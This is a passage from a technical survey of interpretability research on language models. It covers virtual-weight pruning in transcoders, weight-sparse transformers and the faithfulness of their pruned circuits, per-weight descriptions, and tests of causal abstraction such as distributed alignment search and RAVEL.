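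| Output | Weight | Probability given by the model | How often it is correct | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "E" | 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.08 | +0.065 |
| "utions" | 2 | 0.01% | never | 0.0002 | −0.00009 |

The weight to "utions" is twice as large but 400 times less effective, because other contributions have already made "utions" very unlikely. The weight to "E" raises the loss in the four out of five cases where another token is correct, but lowers it enough in the remaining cases to help overall. Most real weights also help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether one is helpful overall. The researchers used a billion tokens for their random samples.

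In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, the weight to "T" came first and the weight to "E" second, and the rest of the top few also led to plausible capital-letter continuations.

### Large weights are sometimes the useful ones

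Large weights are sometimes helpful, as with one feature for Chinese text whose largest weights led to parts of Chinese characters. But a feature that responds mainly to word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights to Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list but left some harmful weights near the top.

Other models show signs of the same problem. *Circuit Insights* (2025) looks up the tokens most strongly connected to a language model's features. For one feature, these include "All", "all" and "ALL", which fit what it responds to. For another, they are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it.

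Even a single node can be hard to understand from its weights. One feature, for example, responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but they don't make it respond to particular positions, because position also reaches the feature through attention and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The most effective weights are negative ones from other kinds of blank space. Code earlier in the text excites the feature through attention on both line breaks and blank spaces, and the negative weights stop it from activating on the spaces.

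### How many weights the model needs

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights kept | Number of weights | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.07 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 7%. For comparison, guessing evenly among all tokens gives a loss of 8.32, and the trained model's loss is 3.38. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level. Performance was poor even with the most effective 1% of the weights, which is about as many weights as the original model has parameters.

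Most of the possible arrows are unnecessary, but tens of millions remain. Each output token has 29,696 incoming virtual weights. If the remaining 15% were spread evenly, each output token would have about 4,450 parents, far too many for anyone to read the graph.

Effectiveness is an imperfect guide, so the researchers also estimated how many weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of the effects are tiny, and the numbers of helpful and harmful weights are similar. But the positive values in the sample add up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones, and the most effective weights are consistently helpful.

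The helpfulness is also concentrated in few weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and that 13.6% account for 99%. The 2.43% amounts to about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. That many might be acceptable if they were easy to interpret, although each output token would still have about 720 parents on average.

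The 2.43% is much less certain than the pruning results. It comes from only about 189 of the sampled weights, and nobody built the pruned model and measured its loss. Scaling the sample up to the whole model gives a total positive helpfulness of about 6 nats, so removing a tenth of it could raise the loss by about 0.6 nats, though removing the harmful weights would offset some of that increase. This assumes the effects of removing weights add up, which they may not.

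Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a graph pruned with them may be wrong on unusual inputs. A weight that has a large effect on only one token in a million will look ineffective. Interference weights could also matter more on inputs that combine features in unfamiliar ways, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights but aren't fully convinced. Removing these weights from the graph is especially risky when looking for rare failures.

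### Dense computation or the wrong nodes

There are two ways to explain why so many weights remain. The model's computation may depend on millions of separate connections, or it may be simple but look complicated because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong nodes. Turner and colleagues favour the second explanation. As in the earlier example of colour and size, the same network can be sparse in one set of coordinates and dense in another.

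They suggest that the model might group tokens by language or part of speech, with general rules such as "a token that ends a word leads to one that begins a word". If 500 tokens end words and 500 begin them, connecting every ending to every beginning takes 250,000 arrows, each slightly helpful. With an extra node for "the word is finished", 500 arrows into the node and 500 out of it make the same connections. A few rules of this kind could explain why so many weights are helpful but hardly any matter much. The transcoder also has some features with several meanings, and the attention heads probably do too, so better features might remove more arrows.

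This is a good reason to keep looking, but nobody has yet found a better basis for this model. The computation may also be partly dense. A one-layer model uses much of its capacity to store which tokens tend to follow which, and English spelling has many exceptions. Whatever its nodes are, the graph may need separate arrows to show that "IN" is followed by "T" more often than by "E". Larger models can work in several steps and may rely more on general rules, so this model's density is weak evidence about theirs.

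Using the Local Interaction Basis, an earlier attempt to find better coordinates, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80–95% of the interactions in GPT2-small before the loss rose by 0.1 nats, but principal components did nearly as well. The result gives limited support to either explanation because the basis can't undo superposition.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try a different kind of node. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one. For any input, only a few parts should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others should hardly change the output, even when the combination is chosen to do the most damage. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, most of the parts were easy to interpret, and the researchers used them to edit by hand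 how the model predicts emotions.

However, splitting up the weights doesn't automatically remove interference. Turner and colleagues point out that the resulting parts also communicate through the residual stream, so the virtual weights between them will include interference too. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested whether an earlier method of this type can separate useful connections from interference in a network where the interference is known. These methods also assume that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. Olah and colleagues give a counterexample of a network that has to double two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, but adding the two mechanisms would give a weight of 4.

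The most direct test of the second explanation would be to rewrite Turner and colleagues' model in a new basis, remove weights in the same way, and compare the losses. The comparison should use the number of remaining weights rather than the percentage, because adding useless nodes lowers the percentage without simplifying the graph. The new nodes would also have to be interpretable, or the graph would be smaller but no easier to read.

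It would also be worth learning scores for the existing 331 million weights jointly, as Arora and colleagues did for the toy network. Turner and colleagues suspect that no other score would do much better than effectiveness, but they measured helpfulness one weight at a time, and the cancelling position inputs show that weights in this model can depend on one another. If joint scores kept the loss low with 1% of the weights, much of the apparent density would come from how the researchers chose which weights to remove, and the current nodes might be better than they seem.

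## Training networks whose units have few connections

Turner and colleagues had hundreds of millions of virtual weights because ordinary training doesn't limit the connections between features. Another approach is to train a network with few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which almost all the weights are exactly zero. They hoped that the networks' own neurons would then make good nodes, without a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder.

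A short post by one of the researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, explains how this differs from earlier methods. Sparse autoencoders make each feature active only occasionally, but any feature may still connect to any other. If most weights are zero, and the nodes are the neurons and the residual channels (the separate coordinates of the residual stream), most pairs of nodes have no connection and there are no interference weights. A neuron with few incoming weights also can't detect a concept spread over hundreds of channels, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

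### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resembled GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and learned to predict Python code. Most had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the others to zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, of which only two may be nonzero. If the weights are 0.50, −0.02, 0 and 0, a training step might change them to 0.51, −0.01, 0.02 and 0. The method keeps 0.51 and 0.02, so a new connection replaces an old one. Training can therefore search for useful connections as well as adjust their strengths. The models started with all their weights, and the number allowed to be nonzero fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. Only about a quarter of the activations at each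 point in the network could be nonzero.

They left one part of the model dense, a table with a score for every pair of tokens. The model adds these scores to its logits, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow which. The table is large but simple to understand. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model had no similar component.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. In one task, it must add to a variable with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

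Their nodes are very small. A node is a neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search learns a number τ for every node, which decides whether the node stays in the circuit:

mask = 1 if τ > 0, otherwise 0

A node with a mask of 0 stays fixed at its average activation over the training data. The search adjusts the values of τ to minimise

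task loss + c × (number of nodes with mask 1)

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The mask jumps from 0 to 1, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the search uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The model's weights don't change, although a final step rescales and shifts the circuit's logits. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

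The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. They were sufficient for the tasks, because the search only accepts circuits that reach the target loss with everything else fixed at its average. To test whether they were also necessary, Gao and colleagues fixed the circuit's nodes at their averages and left the rest of the model alone, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

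The factor of 16 comes from a comparison with the neurons and channels of a dense model, which are poor nodes because of superposition. This comparison doesn't show whether sparse models have smaller circuits than one could find in a dense model with a good set of SAE features.

### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double. The sparse model's circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and does the task almost perfectly.

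Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quote. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both single and double quotes. The other is a quote classifier, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. An attention head in layer 10 uses them to copy the type of quote to the end of the string. The detector supplies the "key", which the head compares with a "query" from the current token to determine where to attend. The classifier supplies the "value", which the head copies.

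With made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Earlier token | Key (quote detector) | Value (quote classifier) | Attention score with a query of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | +1 | 8 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| Any other token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the string opens with a double quote and 20 other tokens follow, the quote gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 20) = 99% of the head's attention. The head outputs 0.99, and the positive sign makes the model predict a double quote. If the string opened with a single quote instead, the output would be −0.99. The query is roughly the same on every input, so the circuit doesn't need to calculate it.

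The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Someone who came across these components without knowing the task could examine all 41, as a graph that holds for every prompt requires. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a person could work out this circuit without examples of the task, but only some of the circuit's nodes keep a single meaning across all the training data.

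The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and studied each by hand for about a day. In a circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, the main components have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

### Counting brackets

Another task is to decide whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit for this task led to a prediction that the researchers could test on the whole model.

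First, the circuit detects opening brackets. An attention head in layer 2 then attends almost evenly to all the tokens so far, so its output is the average of the bracket detector's values over those tokens. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count, because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector is 1 on opening brackets and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

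| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

The complete sparse model did make both kinds of mistake. On long nested lists, its errors tracked the fall in the activation that represents depth. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

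This is some of the best evidence in the paper. The researchers used a circuit from ordinary examples to predict surprising errors on different inputs, and the unpruned model made those errors. Dense models also fail, which suggests that they take an average too, but this evidence is weaker because a dense model could lose track of brackets in a long list for other reasons.

The circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotes. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the simple description omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They checked that this was reasonable, but warn that rescaling can hide superposition.

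### The price of sparse weights

Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, since there are more places to put each connection. However, Gao and colleagues couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

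Training and running sparse models also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as it does for dense models of similar ability. One reason is that AI chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that multiply such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. When the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, a program mostly can't use the faster units. Gao and colleagues expect that even special hardware would not close the gap completely. They think this approach might produce interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but not frontier models.

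The nodes are also imperfect. In more complicated tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that have other functions. Some nodes also carry information in how active they are, not just whether they are active. For example, the node for nesting depth has different activation levels for no list, a list, and a list inside a list.

Removing weights from a trained network would take less compute, but it may not have the same benefits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

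### Bridges to an existing model

Since nobody is likely to deploy a large model with sparse weights, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" placed before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps in the other direction. It is much like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the residual channels of the sparse model.

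The sparse model should also compute each layer's result in a similar way to the dense model, which accurate translation alone doesn't ensure. During training, the researchers therefore ran hybrids of the two models. A hybrid might process a text with the first two layers of the dense model, translate the activations, and finish with the remaining layers of the sparse model. Other hybrids started sparse and finished dense. Training pushed the output of both kinds towards the dense model's output. Each hybrid switched models only once, because allowing more switches would create far too many combinations.

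They tested the bridges with two interventions on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes double quotes from single ones. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, calculated the change that would make this channel indicate a single quote, and used the bridge to translate that change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also changed a channel that helps the sparse model recognise lines ending in a colon, such as "while True:". This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", where it doesn't belong, but the effect was smaller.

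These results show that the bridges can find directions in the dense model that control its behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the dense model has the same circuit, because the bridges compare the models only between layers, and two layers could produce the same result by different steps. Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary.

### Circuits that belong to the pruning

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then ran four checks on whether the circuits described what the models were doing.

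The first was a nonsense version of a task in which the model completes sentences such as "when mia was at the park," with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right answer is "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. A similar loss on the real task took about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have built the circuit from parts that serve other purposes. Earlier research had shown that choosing which parts of a network to keep can produce good results on image tasks even when all the weights are random.

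Drori's second check compared attention patterns. In the full model, an attention head finds the name by attending strongly to it. The circuit for "he" and "she" contains the same head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so it attends equally to every token. The circuit still gives the right answers because the search kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, but it doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

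Pruning can also change what a node means, because deleting other nodes changes its inputs. Drori compared the same nodes before and after pruning and found one that was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the pruned circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. A label based on the circuit may therefore be wrong for the full model.

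The last check used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender, which is correct, or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the wrong rule and gave the right answer a probability near zero when the genders matched.

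Part of the problem may be how the model rescales its activations. A small circuit writes less to the residual stream than the full model does, and the final rescaling step amplifies whatever is there, so a weak signal from a few nodes can look decisive. When Drori held the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They followed the right rule more often in one model but less often in another.

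Gao and colleagues argued that fixing nodes at unusual values should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than help it. This is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but the search looks for nodes that improve performance when fixed. Suppose that after a woman's name, one node raises the logit for "when" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. These effects cancel in the full model, but deleting the second node creates a strong preference for "when".

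A reply to Drori's post described this kind of cancellation and suggested a remedy. After the search has chosen the circuit, an adversary chooses which of the nodes outside it to ablate, to maximize the loss. In the example, it would leave the second node in place, and the preference for "when" would disappear. Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar test when they split weight matrices into parts. The adversary needs limits, however, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

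Drori's results don't necessarily apply to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set them to their average values. Another commenter had usually found that averages gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought averages might have been more faithful, though they gave circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". Drori's models were also much smaller than OpenAI's. And OpenAI's bracket circuit has passed a test like Drori's last one, since it correctly predicted the full model's errors on new inputs, but the paper gives no comparable evidence for the other 19 tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is a weak test, and early on they found it much harder to get good circuits when the deleted nodes took values from other texts.

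Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Circuit size is an unreliable measure of success if the search can shrink circuits by changing what their nodes do, so the comparison behind the factor of 16 would be worth repeating with a stricter search.

### Describing one weight at a time

A sparse model can also be studied without pruning it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from the full model and looked at where the model's predictions changed in ordinary text. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions describing when the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the best function checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

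To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function is true:

recovery = (loss without the weight − loss with the weight restored there) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function is false. Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the function is false lowers the loss to 2.009, the recovery is 0.1. A description passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the function is true for no more than half of the text. The last condition rules out descriptions that cover nearly everything.

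The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a description that passed. In the last column, a description passed only if its average score over ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
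| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of the sparse models' weights have a single short description, a range that doesn't match any of these columns. The last column is the safest to rely on, and it has the largest difference between sparse and dense models. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights passed the strictest test.

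Dense models have few weights that matter much on their own, and descriptions of tiny effects are hard to test. But the sparse models also did better when the researchers compared weights of similar importance. Using a different language model changed the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change the order of the four models.

These results avoid Drori's main objection, because only one weight changes. They also cover ordinary text, so the descriptions aren't limited to one task. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test, and the study covers only MLP layers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of the parameters have explanations, but that majority includes all the zero weights.

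The descriptions are also limited. Most only check for particular tokens, and they show when a weight matters but not what it contributes. They can still reveal more than a label on a node. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect numbers in general, but its nine incoming weights have different descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Transcoders with few connections

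Sparse connections can also be a goal when training the features that explain an ordinary dense model. In an earlier project, *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025), Drori trained cross-layer transcoders in which each feature depends on only some of the features before it. SAEs did the same job for the outputs of the attention layers. For every virtual weight, training also learned a mask of 0 or 1:

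later feature = σ(sum of mask × virtual weight × earlier feature)

Here σ is the activation function, and the sum runs over all earlier features. Each mask is the same for every input, and a mask of 0 removes the connection. Interference weights should mostly disappear, but useful inhibition between features can remain.

During training, the transcoders run both in an ordinary mode, where each one reads the model's real activations, and in a sparse mode, where each feature receives only what its connections supply. The loss penalises reconstruction error in both modes, disagreement between them, and the number of connections. The ordinary mode keeps the features close to the original model. Without it, the sparse version could learn to produce the same activations through a different computation.

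Drori tested this on the six-layer Pythia-70M, with 4,096 features in each dictionary. Reconstruction improved as the number of connections grew, but it was poor even with every connection, because errors in early layers carried over into later ones and many features never activated.

In the version that Drori examined most closely, features had a median of about 100 connections. Many of the strongest made sense. For example, a feature for biographies had indirect inputs from features for words such as "university" and "faculty". Other strong connections didn't make sense, such as one from words like "digital" and "visual" to a feature for tokens that follow the letter "y". A feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 inputs, most of which seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. A single "of" feature could have replaced them, so feature splitting produced many connections for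 a very simple rule.

Drori expected features to become clearly easier to understand only with fewer than about 20 connections. Drori also doubted that these graphs were more informative than the largest virtual weights between ordinary transcoders, but had not compared them, so there is little evidence that the masks help.

The Jacobian SAE, a related method by Farnik and colleagues, penalises the derivatives of an MLP's output features with respect to its input features. It lets a feature have different inputs on different tokens, which is less restrictive but doesn't give a single graph for all texts. *SCALAR* (2025) deals with arrows that only connect a feature to a copy of itself in the next layer. Its "staircase" SAEs let each layer reuse the features of earlier ones, and the reused features make up 55–75% of the active features at any layer.

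Learning masks for large dictionaries would be difficult. There are about 17 million possible connections between two dictionaries of 4,096 features, and a trillion between two dictionaries of a million features. Drori suggests choosing around 1,000 likely connections for each feature early in training and ignoring the others. Sparse attention would need a separate solution, because the method takes the attention weights from the original model.

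Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out intermediate steps, as they may have done with the Copenhagen and Denmark features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of logical functions, where the real steps are known. Limiting the number of connections wouldn't necessarily prevent it, since a graph that skips the intermediate steps can also be sparse.

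## Testing whether a proposed causal graph describes the network

A causal graph can be sparse and readable but still wrong. One way to check is to propose a small causal graph for a task, specify which part of the network should hold each variable, and test whether interventions on the network have the effects that the graph predicts. If they do, the graph is a causal abstraction of the network.

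*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory, in which ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders are all ways of finding or testing a simpler description that is still true of the network.

### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it does so as (a + b) + c. The graph has an intermediate node s = a + b, and the output is s + c. The person also proposes that a particular group of neurons holds s. To test this, we run the network on two inputs:

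base: a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, output 6

source: a = 4, b = 6, c = 8, output 18

We then run the base input again, but give the group of neurons the activations they had on the source input. This is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. In the graph, s changes from 3 to 10 and c is still 3, so the network should now output 13. If the neurons hold something else, the output will be different:

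| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b + c | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| The final total | 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

For a perfect abstraction, this agreement has to hold for every input and every intervention on the chosen neurons. Trained networks rarely achieve that, so researchers measure the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

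IIA = (swaps after which the network's output matches the graph's prediction) / (all swaps)

If the outputs match in 930 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 0.93. For a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives 0.5, so an IIA of 0.6 would be weak evidence for the graph.

A swap gives neurons values that the network produces, unlike setting them to zero. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a weaker kind of abstraction that requires agreement only for values the network produces, since these may be the only ones researchers can check.

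The swap can also give the predicted output when the graph is wrong. If the neurons hold a and b separately and a later layer adds them, the output after the swap is still 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, as the graph predicts. To rule this out, one has to look for a smaller part of the group that holds a alone.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable may also be spread over many neurons, each of which helps to store other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

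h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "true"

Suppose we guess that h₁ holds x₁. We run the network on the base input (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value from the source input (1, 1). If the guess is right, both inputs should now count as 1 and the answer should be "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and the output is −0.26, or "false". If we first undo the rotation, we get two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first one turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or "true". The proposed graph was right, but its variables are stored in the rotated coordinates rather than in single neurons.

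Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for larger networks. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. DAS then performs many swaps in the rotated space, rotates the result back, and compares the network's output with the graph's prediction. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the two agree, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z), which is true if both pairs match or neither does. They proposed a graph with one node for w = x and another for y = z. In the first layer, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00, while a direct search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. A rival graph, whose only intermediate node stores the first object, stayed near 0.5. The 1.00 is a little inflated because it is the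 best of three runs and was measured on the data used to train the rotation.

To check for the blind spot, they also searched within the dimensions for w = x for a part that encoded the first object, but found none that did better than chance (0.51). The network apparently computed the equality and discarded the objects.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model used here to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A node for "the first word implies the second" reached an IIA of 1.00, but a further rotation could isolate the identity of a word with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. The node therefore encoded the identities of the two words, and the model had not yet computed the relation that the label described.

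### Changing one attribute of a city

Changing a good node should also leave other attributes unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark to test this. It covers five kinds of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with at least four attributes. For cities, these include country, continent, language and time zone.

Suppose a method claims to have found the feature for a city's continent in Llama2-7B, a language model. The researchers give the model a prompt about Paris, but set the feature to the value it has in a sentence about Tokyo. When the prompt asks for the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". When it asks for the language, the model should still answer "French". The benchmark measures both:

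Cause = how often the chosen attribute changes to the new entity's value

Iso = how often the other attributes keep their original values

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

A feature that changes nothing has a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score near 1, so it gets about 50% overall. A feature that changes every attribute also gets about 50%, because its two scores are reversed. Scores well above 50% therefore require some separation between the target attribute and the others. The table gives the overall scores for entities and for prompts that the methods had not seen in training.

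| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Choosing single neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Choosing single neurons, multi-task | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Ordinary DAS learns only to change the chosen attribute. The multi-task version also learns to preserve the others, which the benchmark rewards. The sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learned its features without labels, and a classifier picked out the relevant ones afterwards. Its reconstruction errors may also have disturbed the model's answers. The comparison is therefore a harsh test of autoencoders. It is good evidence that training on interventions helps when the attributes are known in advance, although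 even the best method scored far below 100%.

Some attributes were hard to separate with every method that used labels, particularly country from language and latitude from longitude. This may reflect how the model works rather than a failure of the methods. If Llama derives a city's language from its country, the correct graph has an arrow from country to language, and changing the country should also change the language, which the Iso score would count as an error.

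The result also depends on the layer. For the country attribute, the Iso score of multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a researcher who looked only at early layers would think the attributes are more entangled than they are in later layers.

### Any algorithm in any network

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network that can do the task.

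In the sum example, suppose the network computes a + (b + c) and every input produces different activations in some layer. A flexible enough map can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from its activations, calculate a + b = 3, put the 3 in one new coordinate, and keep the rest of the information in the others. The swap then replaces the 3 with 10. No real input produces a 10 together with the rest of (1, 2, 3), so the map can translate this combination back into any unassigned activations from which the later layers output 13. The network then passes the test for (a + b) + c although it never computed a + b.

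The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations, that the set of inputs is countable, and that every output can be reached from every layer. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the graph's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions. A rotation usually can't be adjusted to produce a separate result for every possible swap, because it applies the same transformation to every input. A rotation of 16 neurons, for example, has only 120 adjustable angles, which is far too few.

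The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. On the task with four objects, rotations did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in the original experiments. Flexible maps, which were themselves neural networks, worked almost perfectly in all three layers. These maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network whose weights were still random.

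They then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed graph has one intermediate node, which represents whether the giver was named first or second. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. An untrained model can't do this task, so the map must have supplied the ability. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

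For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test at several stages of training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The IIA of a flexible eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, even before training, whereas the IIA of a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This suggests that rotations reveal more about the model, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. The rotation's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task itself.

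A test limited to linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but we learn almost nothing from a test that allows any map.

### Restricting the map

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago when they argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that the definition needs restrictions. In their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, so a claim about implementation is incomplete unless it specifies the class.

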